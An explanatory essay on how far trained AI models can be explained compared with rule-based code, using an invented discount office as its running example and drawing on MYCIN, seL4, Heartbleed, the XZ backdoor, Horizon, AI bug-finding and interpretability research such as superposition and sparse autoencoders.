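# How far AI systems can be explained compared with rule-based code, and when full transparency is required

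## Rules people write and models that are trained

The transparency of a computer system that makes decisions is the extent to which people can find out how it gets from its inputs to its output. This depends a good deal on how the system was made. In *rule-based code*, a person or an AI has written the decision steps as explicit rules. A computer produces a *trained model* by repeatedly adjusting a set of numbers, called *weights*, until the model's outputs fit a stock of examples. Chatbots, image recognisers and most other things now called AI are trained models. Beisbart (2026) observes in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* that even computing specialists often struggle to work out why an AI system gave the answer it did. Such systems are usually called "opaque".

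The difference is easiest to see where both sorts of program do the same job. Take an invented public office that grants a discount on household electricity bills. (Spain has a real program for a similar job, BOSCO.)

### The discount as six rules

Put into plain English, the office's program runs as follows:

1. If the household has five or more members, grant the discount and stop.
2. Set the income limit at 12,000 euros a year.
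3. Add 4,000 euros to the limit for each member after the first.
4. If the applicant draws a pension, add 2,000 euros to the limit.
5. If the household's income is at or below the limit, grant the discount.
6. Otherwise, refuse it.

Marta draws a pension and lives with her husband on 17,000 euros a year. Line 1 does not apply to a household of two. Line 2 sets the limit at 12,000 euros, line 3 raises it to 16,000 and line 4 to 18,000. Her income is below that, so she gets the discount under line 5. Anyone with the six lines and her form can redo this by hand, and can also tell her that she would not have got the discount with an income of 18,001 euros.

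An income limit is easy to write as a rule, but many decisions are not. In *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give a rule that counts a review as positive if it contains "love" without "don't" in front. The rule is clear, but it wrongly counts "I would love to have my two hours back" as positive. They note that such rules break as circumstances change, and that people find it hard to write reliable rules when many features interact. Developers therefore train models to make such decisions instead of writing the rules by hand.

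### The same decision from four numbers

Suppose the office still has the files from the years when clerks decided each case by hand. It can fit a small scorer to those decisions, by a standard method with the name logistic regression. The scorer takes three inputs: income in thousands of euros, the number of household members, and a 1 or 0 for pension or no pension. It multiplies each by a weight and adds a constant, the *bias*:

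score = 3.4 − 0.4 × income + 1.5 × members + 0.3 × pension

Marta's score is 3.4 − 6.8 + 3.0 + 0.3 = −0.1. A fixed formula, the sigmoid 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), converts this score into a probability of 0.475. The office grants the discount above 0.5, so Marta narrowly misses it under the scorer, although she qualifies under the six rules.

The pension weight of 0.3 came from training, not from a person's choice. Training starts from arbitrary numbers, scores the old cases, compares each result with the clerk's decision, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the gap. If the files contain a household exactly like Marta's, and the clerk granted the discount, the gap is 1 − 0.475 = 0.525. With a step size of 0.01, that one case moves the pension weight from 0.3 to about 0.305. Other cases move it back, and the final value is where thousands of these adjustments roughly balance.

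Four numbers are few enough for a person to read. Dividing through by 0.4 turns the scorer into a rule with a limit of 12,250 euros for a person living alone, plus 3,750 for each additional member and 750 for a pension. A model that a person can follow directly in this way is a *readable model*. Marta's problem is that her pension raises the limit by 750 euros instead of 2,000. The rule doesn't show why the pension counts for so little. The clerks may often have overlooked the supplement, but only the old files could show that.

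The scorer also has no equivalent of line 1, and no choice of weights would give it one. Under the rules, a single person on 10,000 euros and a family of five on 90,000 both get the discount, but a household halfway between them, three people on 50,000, does not. A weighted sum always gives the halfway household the average of the other two scores, so if both of those are above zero, its score is too. A model would need more than one sum to reproduce the rules.

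### From four numbers to a trillion

A *neuron* is a unit that computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a bias and passes the result through a function such as the sigmoid. The idea began as a simplified model of the biological cell, but Jurafsky and Martin (2024) note in *Neural Networks* that modern use no longer draws on the biology. A *neural network* consists of many neurons in *layers*, with the outputs of one layer serving as inputs to the next. The layers between input and output are *hidden layers*. A network with two layers can compute some very simple functions that a single neuron cannot, such as "one or the other but not both". Jurafsky and Martin cite a 1969 proof by Minsky and Papert that a single neuron has this limit.

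Two layers would also handle the large families. A hidden neuron that computes 20 × members − 90 and applies the sigmoid outputs almost exactly 0 for four members and almost exactly 1 for five. If that output has a big enough weight in the final sum, the scorer reproduces line 1. This neuron's function is obvious because a person designed it. In a real network, training also sets the weights of the hidden neurons, and they aren't labeled with what they do. One neuron may respond to several things at once, or several may perform one function together.

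Trained models are also very large. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) reports that ResNet, a popular image classifier at the time, has about 50 million learned parameters (weights and biases) and performs about 10 billion arithmetic operations to classify one picture. That is small by today's standards. In October 2026 the French company Mistral released Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters that anyone may download (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Reading those parameters at one per second, without sleep, would take a person more than 31,000 years.

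Large 4 is a *language model*, a network that assigns a probability to every possible next word of a text. A chatbot writes by picking a word, adding it to the text and running the network again. The office could paste Marta's application into a chatbot and ask whether to grant the discount. Jurafsky and Martin list this as one of the ordinary ways to classify a text, but warn that language models often make things up and may be unable to explain their choice.

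The software that does the multiplying and adding in such a model is ordinary, fairly short code, and so is the procedure that trained it. But people cannot read the result of the training. An *opaque model* is a trained model whose decision process people cannot follow, even when they have its weights.

### Four things "transparent" can mean

*Disclosure* means that the code or the weights are available for others to inspect. It comes in degrees. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the accepted definition of open source requires, though it also describes a Swiss public consortium that published weights, data and training code together. A person can have all trillion of a model's weights and still not know why the answer to Marta was no. Ananny and Crawford, in *Seeing without knowing*, criticise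 the habit of equating seeing a system with knowing how it works.

*Traceability* means that people can follow each output back to the stated rules and inputs that produced it. The office could offer this while keeping its program secret if it showed the calculation in every letter: 12,000 + 4,000 + 2,000 = 18,000; your income is 17,000, so the discount is granted. An engineer can log every multiplication in a large network, but will find only weights behind the output, not a stated rule.

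*Comprehension* means that a person understands the system well enough to predict what it will do in new cases. A charity worker who has seen two thousand of the office's letters may be able to do that without seeing the code. A trace can be perfect without giving any comprehension. For a family of six, the trace is one step long (line 1, stop), so nobody could learn from it that an income limit exists. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, makes this objection to definitions that require only that a person can step through the calculation from one input to one output. A vast program would meet such a definition if a person could follow its simplest path, such as one that leads straight to an error message. Comprehension also depends on who is looking. Marta may be unable to read a programming language that her nephew reads easily.

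*Verification* means proving that a system always has a stated property. One such property is that no household on 12,000 euros or less goes without the discount. For the six rules the proof is short, because the limit starts at 12,000 and no line lowers it. The property also holds for the scorer. At an income of 12,000, a person living alone without a pension gets the lowest possible score, 3.4 − 4.8 + 1.5 = 0.1, which is above zero, and a lower income only raises the score. An inspector could check this privately and publish the result, so verification does not require disclosing the system to the public. But the proof covers only the stated property, and the scorer passes even though Marta still pays the full bill. Creel notes that formal guarantees about performance exist for perceptrons, the early artificial neurons with a yes-or-no output. These guarantees rarely carry over to the deep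 networks that scientists and companies use.

*Full transparency* means disclosure, traceability and comprehension together, for the people entitled to them. Verification is separate, because a proof can hold for a system that hardly anyone can read.

### Creel's three levels

Creel, a philosopher of science, uses a different set of distinctions, between three kinds of transparency. *Functional* transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out, meaning the high-level rules that turn input into output. *Structural* transparency is knowing how the code realises that algorithm. *Run* transparency is knowing the program as it ran on one occasion, with its actual hardware and data. Any of them can occur without the others. Marta can learn the algorithm from an accurate leaflet with the six rules while knowing nothing about the code, which might be a spreadsheet or a thousand lines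 of Python. A particular run can also go wrong when both the rules and the code are correct. If a single bit flips in the computer's memory, her stored income can change from 17,000 to 49,768 euros. Creel gives the example of balloon-borne telescopes, where cosmic rays flip bits and corrupt the measurements.

A program can be transparent at some levels and not at others. In 1976, Appel and Haken used a computer to help prove that four colours are enough for any map. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) classes their program as fully transparent in algorithm and in code, although the resulting proof was too long for any person to survey.

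Neural networks are harder to classify. Creel argues that someone with the weights can trace how a smaller network handles a new image, and so in a sense see how the code realises the algorithm. But the network lacks functional transparency, because nobody can state the procedure it has learned. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) argues that deep networks lack structural transparency too, because it is unclear how the weights realise whatever the network learned. The disagreement is limited, since on both accounts people know the procedure used to train the network but not the one it learned.

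Creel's functional and structural levels both fall under comprehension, and run transparency is close to traceability but also covers the hardware and the data. Disclosure has no counterpart because Creel deliberately leaves out secrecy and lack of training and considers only the opacity that troubles skilled people. That scope suits a physics laboratory, but secrecy and lack of training are probably a large part of the problem for people who apply for a discount.

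### Complete, faithful and just

A *complete explanation* of a system is an account that lets someone work out its output correctly for every input. The six lines are a complete explanation, and so is the full list of a network's weights and operations. Gilpin and colleagues agree that revealing all the mathematics of a self-contained program always gives a perfectly complete explanation. They worry that the most accurate explanations are hard for people to interpret, while the easy ones often have little predictive power.

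An explanation is *faithful* if it matches what the system actually computes, which is a separate requirement from completeness. "Your income of 17,000 euros exceeded the limit of 16,750 for your household" is faithful to how the scorer treated Marta but far from complete. A table of every possible household with its result would be complete but unfaithful as a description of how the scorer works, because the scorer does not look results up. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) reports a similar distinction from earlier work by Kulesza and colleagues, who called an explanation sound if it was nothing but the truth and complete if it was the whole truth. In their study of a recommendation system, completeness mattered for whether people formed an accurate picture of the system.

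The more dangerous mistake is to confuse a convincing explanation with a faithful one. Suppose the office adds a second program that writes refusal letters in the style of the old clerks, and Marta's letter says her income was too high even with the usual 2,000 euro allowance for her pension. This sounds right but is false, because the scorer allowed her only 750. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call this convincing quality plausibility. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when a judge relies on it to predict reoffending. The US standards institute NIST (2021) also separates the two, with one principle for explanations that users can understand and another for explanations that correctly reflect the system's process.

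Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that strict faithfulness is attainable. They argue that an interpretation only approximates the model, so it loses information and will misrepresent the model on some inputs. They would rather measure degrees of faithfulness than require it in full. Their argument applies wherever the explanation is simpler than the thing it explains, but not to the six rules, because that program is short enough to serve as its own explanation.

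Even a complete and faithful explanation leaves open whether the decision was right. Gilpin and colleagues distinguish "why" questions from "why-should" questions. Suppose a family of five on 90,000 euros gets the discount and a pensioner living alone on 14,500 does not. The "why" question is fully answered by the code, since the family qualifies under line 1 and the pensioner's limit is 14,000. Whether the office should treat them this way depends on the purpose of the discount, which is not a matter of code. With the scorer, the fault may lie in the data. Creel's example is the risk score that courts use in bail and sentencing. Where police arrest one racial group more readily for the same conduct, a score that counts earlier arrests reproduces that bias, and it can be found only by learning how the data were produced, not by studying the algorithm or the code.

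Marta mostly needs a true reason for the decision in her case and a way to contest it. An auditor also needs the files, and an engineer changing the program needs to predict what the change will do. An office choosing between six lines of code and a trained network must therefore decide which of the four properties it needs, who needs them, and what it will give up to have them.

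## How well people understand ordinary code

Six lines of rules are easy to follow, but an office that chooses rules over a trained network will seldom end up with a program that short. Working programs often run to thousands or millions of lines, written over many years by people who may since have left. How transparent rule-based code is in practice depends on how well people can still follow it at that size.

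### What MYCIN could explain

The best case for written rules is MYCIN, a program built at Stanford University in the 1970s to advise doctors on serious infections. It used a few hundred if-then rules that the researchers had drawn up with specialists. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues) reproduces part of a consultation. MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. The program replies that it is trying to determine the category of the bacterium, lists what it has already established, and prints the rule it is applying: if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's certainty scale) that the organism is one of the enterobacteria, a family that includes many gut bacteria. A second WHY brings up the next rule in the chain, which uses the category to identify the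 organism. The doctor can also type HOW to ask where an established fact came from. For one fact, MYCIN names Rule 027. For another, it answers "You said so" and gives the number of the question.

MYCIN could explain its reasoning because it kept a record of every goal it worked on, every rule it tried and, when a rule failed, the condition that failed. The researchers had also built the rules from only 60 building blocks, each with a ready-made English phrase, so the program could translate any rule into English. The explanation was faithful as well as readable because the text on the screen was a translation of the rule that had just run.

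MYCIN's explanations still left out the reasons for its rules. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey argued that the rules rest on a deeper knowledge of disease that they don't include. For example, MYCIN could print its rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight, but not the reason, which is that the drug stains growing teeth. A doctor who doesn't know the reason can't tell when it would be right to break the rule. The discount office has the same problem with line 4 of its program. Somebody presumably had a reason for choosing 2,000 euros, but the code doesn't contain it. There is usually a colleague to ask or a file to check, but there may be neither if an AI wrote the line.

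### What size does to a set of rules

Digital Equipment Corporation, an American computer maker, began using a program called XCON in 1980 to work out which parts each customer's order needed. XCON started with several hundred rules and grew to about 2,500. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with an accuracy of 95 to 98%. At a minute per rule, a person could read the whole program in about 42 hours.

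Rules affect each other, which makes a program harder to understand. Suppose the discount office adds a rule that refuses anyone with a second home. A family of five with a holiday flat gets nothing if the programmer puts the rule before line 1, but gets the discount if it goes after line 1, because the program stops before reaching it. Every line is equally readable in both versions. A program with 2,500 rules has more than three million pairs of rules, and at a minute per pair, one person would need about 26 years of full-time work to check them all for surprises like this.

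People also cannot simply test every case. A program whose result depends on 40 independent yes-or-no conditions has 2^40 possible inputs, or about 1.1 trillion. A clerk who checked one per second would need almost 35,000 years. A computer that ran a million per second would finish in under two weeks, but someone would still have to know the right answer for each. *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed* (Wheeler, 2014), an essay on a security flaw, gives the more extreme example of a program that adds two 64-bit numbers. It has 2^128 possible inputs, and an ordinary processor would need 13.5 sextillion years to test them.

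A program with too many possible inputs to test can still be easy to understand if one short description covers them all. Addition is one example, and another is a program that grants a discount to anyone who answers yes to at least 20 of 40 questions. Programs become hard to understand when they have so many exceptions, and exceptions to exceptions, that no short description fits. Old administrative programs tend to be like this because the regulations behind them are.

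### What no procedure can decide

There is a mathematical limit to how much of the checking a computer can take over. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a procedure existed, someone could use it to write a new program that takes the text of any program, finds out whether that program would stop when given its own text, and does the opposite, running forever if the answer is yes and stopping if the answer is no. Given its own text, the new program would stop if and only if it didn't stop, so the procedure cannot exist.

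Henry Gordon Rice extended this result in 1951 to almost anything one might ask about what programs do. Take the question whether a discount program ever refuses a household on 12,000 euros or less, and suppose that a checker could answer it for every possible program. Now pick any program P and any input, and write a new discount program with two steps:

1. Run P on that input and ignore the result.
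2. Refuse every applicant.

If P stops, the new program then refuses everybody, including poor households. If P never stops, the new program never reaches its second step, so it refuses nobody. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore show whether P stops, and Turing had shown that no procedure can determine this for every P. With a suitable second step, the construction works for any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

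Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but people can still prove things about a particular program, such as that the six rules never refuse a household on 12,000 euros. Because of the theorem, practical checking tools miss some faults, raise some false alarms or sometimes give no answer. The theorem doesn't apply to a network that classifies a single picture, because the network performs a fixed number of operations and always stops. This is little practical help, since there are millions of weights to reason about.

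### Proof for one program

seL4 shows what a proof about a real program costs. It is a kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls what all the other programs on a machine may do. *seL4*, the 2009 paper that announced the proof, describes it as the first for a complete general-purpose kernel. It establishes that the code always behaves as its specification requires, and so that the kernel never crashes or performs an unsafe operation.

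The kernel has 8,700 lines in the programming language C and 600 in assembly code, which is closer to the machine's instructions. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, the original proof covered 7,500 of the C lines. The proof was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for every line proved, and a computer checked each step. Design, documentation, programming and proof together took about 25 person-years, including new research and tools. That is fewer than two lines of kernel per working day.

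The 2009 seL4 proof assumed the correctness of the hardware, the assembly code and the compiler, which translates C into machine instructions. Later work extended the proof to the translated code, so the compiler no longer needs to be trusted. The seL4 project still runs tests, partly to cover code whose correctness the proof assumes. People must also judge whether the specification describes the right behaviour, because no proof can establish that.

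### Open code with unnoticed faults

Hardly any software gets this treatment. For most programs, people rely on the hope that someone competent has read the code, especially if it is open source, meaning its licence lets anyone inspect, change and share it.

OpenSSL is an open-source library that encrypts traffic for a large share of the world's websites. It lets one computer check that its connection to another is still alive. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the message back. On 31 December 2011 the project added code for this that never compared the stated length with the real one. An attacker could send a single word, claim it was 64,000 characters long, and get back the word plus whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, in *The Matter of Heartbleed*,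 estimate that the flaw initially affected between 24% and 55% of popular websites with encrypted connections.

Anyone could read this code, but nobody reported the mistake for almost 27 months. Neel Mehta of Google found it on 21 March 2014 while reviewing the source. On 2 April, engineers at the Finnish company Codenomicon also found it, by fuzzing, which means feeding a program large amounts of malformed input to see what breaks.

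Wheeler explains why so many earlier checks had missed Heartbleed. Programmers mostly test programs with correct input, but attackers send incorrect input. OpenSSL was too complex for tools that scan source code for known kinds of mistake. Other tools report which lines the tests have run, but they can't detect missing code. OpenSSL also had only one full-time developer. Security researchers make mistakes too. The scanner that Durumeric and colleagues used to look for Heartbleed had a bug that recorded a server as safe whenever the test timed out, and they estimated its false negative rate at 6.5 to 10.5%.

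Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, lasted much longer. Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to record events. From 2013 it had a feature that recognised certain expressions in the text it was recording and looked them up at an outside address. Programs often record what users type, so an attacker could enter such an expression in a login box, and the library would fetch code from the attacker's server and run it. Each part worked as its author intended, but the combination was dangerous. An engineer at Alibaba's cloud division reported the problem eight years later, on 24 November 2021, according to Industrial Cyber's *CSRB report not aware of any significant Log4j-based attacks*. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated, called the flaw "endemic" and expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer.

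The XZ Utils case was sabotage. XZ is a compression tool that comes with most versions of Linux. A contributor who had spent about two years gaining its maintainer's trust hid a back door in it, aimed at the program administrators use to log in to servers remotely. The back door went out with two releases, in late February and on 9 March 2024. Most of it was in the project's public files, disguised as compressed test data. Someone looking through those files would have seen nothing wrong, according to *Security Alert* (2024). Another part was only in the packaged version that people downloaded.

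Freund (2024) announced the discovery on 29 March in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*. He found the back door while investigating why remote logins were using too much processor time and why a memory-checking tool was reporting odd errors, not while auditing XZ. Disclosure did help here, because Freund could trace the symptoms through the published files, and the back door lasted only about five weeks. He also judged from several weeks of the contributor's activity that the contributor was probably involved. Three hours later, Delalande (2024) replied, hoping that recent Linux kernel changes involving the same person would get extra scrutiny.

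### Code that outsiders cannot see

The XZ back door worked partly because the source code people read differed slightly from the program they ran. In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described how a program could contain a back door that appears in no source code at all. An attacker could modify a compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it translates the login program. The login program's source would stay clean, but the compiler's source would reveal the change. So the attacker also makes the compiler copy both modifications into any new version of itself that it translates, then deletes them from the compiler's source. From then on, every new version of the compiler carries the back door.

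One defence against a doctored compiler is to rebuild it with a second, unrelated compiler and compare the results bit by bit. But someone has to run this check and trust that the same attacker didn't doctor both compilers. Thompson concluded that reading source code can't fully protect anyone from a program built with other people's tools.

Outsiders can't examine closed code. The British Post Office installed an accounting system called Horizon in its branches from 1999. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the people who ran the branch responsible. Courts convicted more than 900 of them in cases that relied on Horizon's figures. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, and defendants could hardly produce such evidence without the code or the error records. Some of the shortfalls were not real. In one later incident,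 in Dalmellington in Scotland, Horizon recorded a single £8,000 cash transfer four times and so showed a shortfall of £24,000. In 2019, after experts for both sides had examined internal records, the High Court found that bugs had caused false shortfalls. Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions by statute in 2024.

Horizon was ordinary rule-based code. Engineers at Fujitsu, the company that ran it, kept a log of known errors and could in principle trace a false shortfall to the lines of code that produced it, while the accused had only the figures. Publishing the code alone would probably not have exposed the bugs, given how long Heartbleed went unnoticed in public code. But a defence expert would have had a particular discrepancy to trace, much as Freund had his slow logins.

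### AI models as readers of code

Disclosing code is of little use if nobody capable reads it. In 2026, AI models began reading it on a large scale and found faults that people had overlooked for decades.

The most serious were two flaws in PHP, an open-source programming language that runs on nearly 70% of websites. They let an attacker take over a web server without a password. *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) reports that both had existed for decades and that governments from the US to Japan told companies to install the fix or consider taking their sites down. The security firm Calif found one of the flaws with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, another firm, Wiz, independently found both. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) dates the discovery to August. The companies involved tried to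 keep the discovery secret until the fix was ready in October, and many sites went offline as a precaution just before its release.

Other finds were nearly as old. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes a flaw in EDK II, the open-source project behind most server startup software. Earlier that year, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. InfoQ (2026) covered a 23-year-old flaw in Linux and quoted the security researcher Thomas Ptacek on how language models differ from older tools. Pattern scanners produce long lists of possible bugs for people to sort, and fuzzers produce crashes without context, while a language model can form a hypothesis about a flaw, test it, and explain how an attacker's input would reach it. The user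 needs little skill. Otto (2026), in *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, describes using two free models to find a critical flaw in a WordPress plugin in six hours, with no coding experience. The plugin was used by more than 40,000 sites.

Someone still has to check each report, and volunteers do most of that work. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a data-transfer tool with many billions of installations, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws in February 2026 after a flood of AI-written reports about functions that didn't exist and crashes that never happened. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) told a conference that by October the reports were mostly good, but there were a great many of them, often duplicates. The models were still weak at judging whether a bug mattered for security, and each report took hours or days to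 assess. Google fared worse. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that invalid AI-written submissions had overwhelmed its reviewers. In *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, Zorz (2026) describes a survey in which maintainers of large projects ranked burnout as their top concern.

These tools make disclosure more useful, but mainly where someone can fix the code and get the fix installed quickly. Attackers can run the same models on the same files. Two firms found the PHP flaws independently, so a criminal group could have found them too. Anthropic expects that its firmware fix may take months to reach machines in use. For a small project with one overworked maintainer, the extra scrutiny could easily make security worse for a while.

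A model can also recognise these flaws without knowing what the program is for, because letting a stranger read a server's memory, for example, is a fault in almost any program. But if the law gives pensioners an allowance of 2,500 euros and line 4 of the office's program adds 2,000, the program still runs without errors. A reviewer, human or AI, can find the mistake only by comparing the code with the law.

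### What survives of the difference

A reviewer can check written code against the regulation it is meant to implement by searching a million-line program for "pension" and comparing the matching lines with the regulation. The names can mislead, because a variable called "pension supplement" may hold something else, and in an old program the code for the supplement may be spread over a dozen files. Still, the reviewer has parts to look for, which a person or an AI named for a purpose.

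Programmers can also trace a known fault to specific lines of code. OpenSSL's developers fixed Heartbleed by adding a few lines that discard any message whose stated length exceeds its real one, and a programmer who reads them can see why they work. The office can correct line 4 by changing 2,000 to 2,500. It can also work out that the change will benefit pensioners in households of fewer than five whose income is above the old limit by no more than 500 euros. In a program the size of XCON, such a change might have unforeseen side effects, but the old line is on record and a programmer can restore it.

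The four-number scorer can be repaired in nearly the same way, because raising the pension weight from 0.3 to 1.0 gives pensioners exactly the 2,500 euros. A network with a trillion weights has no line 4 to edit and usually no single weight for pensions. Its developers can train it further on corrected cases and test whether pensioners now fare better. They can list every weight that changed, but they generally can't tell from the list which changes made the difference or who else will now get a different answer.

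## What is known about the inside of a trained network

Developers who retrain a network know every weight and every operation that the computer performs with it, but they may still be unable to tell which of the changed weights made the difference. In a 2016 article, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished this kind of opacity, which comes from the scale and form of the computation, from two more familiar kinds. A company or government may keep a system secret, or people may lack the skill to read it.

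Publishing a system ends the secrecy, and an expert can supply the skill needed to read it. Both would have helped the people whom English courts convicted on Horizon's figures. Neither removes the opacity that comes from scale and form, because experts face it too. One of Burrell's examples was a small network that recognises handwritten digits. A person might describe an 8 as one loop on top of another, but the network's hidden neurons didn't divide the job into loops, strokes or any other parts a person would use. Written programs can also be too large to take in, as XCON was with its 2,500 rules, but someone who opened XCON at any point would still find a rule about computer parts.

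Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inside of networks, told Robert Wiblin in a 2025 interview that networks are "only kind of a black box", because people know all the mathematics but not what the numbers mean. He compared training to evolution, since neither process favours results that people can understand. Biologists have still learned a great deal about living things, and Nanda hopes for similar progress from *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks.

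### Neurons that respond to several things

Researchers can start with a single neuron, running many images or texts through the network and noting which ones activate it most strongly. Some early results with image networks were encouraging. *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* describes neurons that responded to curves at a particular angle, and others that detected cars by combining windows, a car body and wheels, much as a procedure written by a programmer might.

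Other neurons fitted no single description. In InceptionV1, an image recogniser that early researchers used as their standard test case, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron *polysemantic*, which means it has several meanings. When this neuron fires, nobody can tell from it alone whether the picture shows a cat or a car.

Language models looked harder to explain. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls two measurements from 2023. Researchers at Anthropic scored the neurons of a small language model from 0 to 14 for how well a person could explain them, and the median neuron got 0. A project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

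The leading explanation was *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network has more things to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each thing by a combination of neurons and uses every neuron in many combinations. In a small example from Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Three neurons make only three pairs, so this network gains nothing, but 100 neurons make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

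Sharing neurons in this way causes interference. If a picture shows a cat on a chair, all three neurons fire, and later layers receive the same signal as they would if there were bread as well. The scheme works only when few of the things occur together. This is usually so, since a typical sentence mentions hardly any of the thousands of things a language model can recognise. In September 2022, Anthropic researchers reported in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's online journal for this work, that they had built networks small enough to show exactly how polysemantic neurons arise.

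If superposition is also the right account of large networks, studying their neurons one at a time will reveal little, because the meaning is in combinations of neurons. Training could have produced many other combinations that worked just as well.

### Untangling one network with another

From 2023, researchers tried to recover the combinations with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that they train on the first one's activity. It works like this:

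1. Run the language model on a large amount of text and record the outputs of one layer, say 512 numbers for each word.
2. Train the second network to turn those 512 numbers into a much longer list, say 4,096 numbers, and then to rebuild the original 512 from the list.
3. During training, add a penalty for every number in the long list that isn't zero, so that the second network learns to use only a few of them at a time.
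4. For each of the 4,096 positions in the list, collect the texts that produce the highest values there, and look for what they have in common.

In the usual version, training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt numbers plus λ times the sum of the numbers in the long list. A larger λ puts more zeros in the list, which makes it easier to read but makes the rebuilt numbers less accurate. If training works, "cat", "chair" and "bread", which shared neurons in the original model, each get their own position in the list. Researchers call such a position a *feature*.

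The first results were good. In a model with only 512 neurons, the method found a feature that stood for God. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* said that the next main obstacle to interpreting large models was "engineering rather than science".

But the rebuilt numbers were not close enough to the originals. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that when a sparse autoencoder's version replaces the originals at a single layer, a language model usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The autoencoder had therefore left out information that the model uses to predict text. Chris Potts of Stanford University, in *Methodological disaster zone*, points to AxBench, a benchmark on which sparse autoencoders did worse than even simple methods.

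A readable label may also mean very little. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found spots in its brain that seemed to register the people's emotions, because they had tested many spots without correcting for chance. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that sparse autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing that an explanation could correctly describe.

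By the end of 2025, part of the field had lowered its aims. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained that his team was giving up on reverse-engineering whole models in favour of work it could check on a concrete safety task. Sparse autoencoders remained in use. In June, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) called them a valuable tool and described a new variant.

### Describing what a neuron does

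In October 2026, Cammarata argued that the detour had been unnecessary. He had helped to find the original evidence for superposition and now works at Goodfire, a company that studies the inside of AI models. His essay started a public argument about whether networks are understandable, in which people often meant different things by "understandable". Describing a neuron and tracing one answer through the model are different tasks, and a person might manage both without being able to predict what the model will do next.

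Cammarata's claim is mainly about describing neurons. He re-examined InceptionV1 and concluded that its design had made the later layers messy. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, he could easily interpret 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer, where he had once been able to interpret almost none. The neuron for cats and cars turned out to respond to a V shape that both have, according to a summary of MIT Technology Review's report in *Media Monitor* (2026). The best-known example of superposition was a circuit that seemed to store "car" in a set of neurons for dogs. Cammarata now says this was a misreading, because no later part of the network uses that combination.

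For Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron *poles* have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs, while 2 to 4% remain unexplained. A pole is one of the two directions in which a neuron can fire, positive or negative. Researchers describe the two separately because they can have different jobs. A neuron in a recent language model computes two weighted sums. It multiplies one of them, the gate, by the gate's own sigmoid, which leaves large positive values almost unchanged and brings large negative values close to zero. It then multiplies the result by the other sum. With a gate of 4, the output is about 11.8 if the other sum is 3 and about −11.8 if it is −3. With a gate of −6, the output is close to zero in both cases.

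Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis and the audits preliminary. The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak a response the researcher includes. One neuron fires strongly for the Titanic and weakly for other voyages and for steam engines, which could count as one job or three. He thinks most neurons with several jobs started with one and extended it. For example, a neuron that first responded to the letters "iy" later also responded to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", where those two letters never appear together. This explains how the neuron came to respond to all three, but someone who sees it fire still can't tell which one set it off.

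*Media Monitor* reports that Potts considered the essay little more than a hunch. On 10 November, Goodfire followed it with measurements. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied another Alibaba model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this *mixture-of-experts* model, the neurons are divided into groups called experts, and a router picks a few experts for each *token* (a word or piece of a word).

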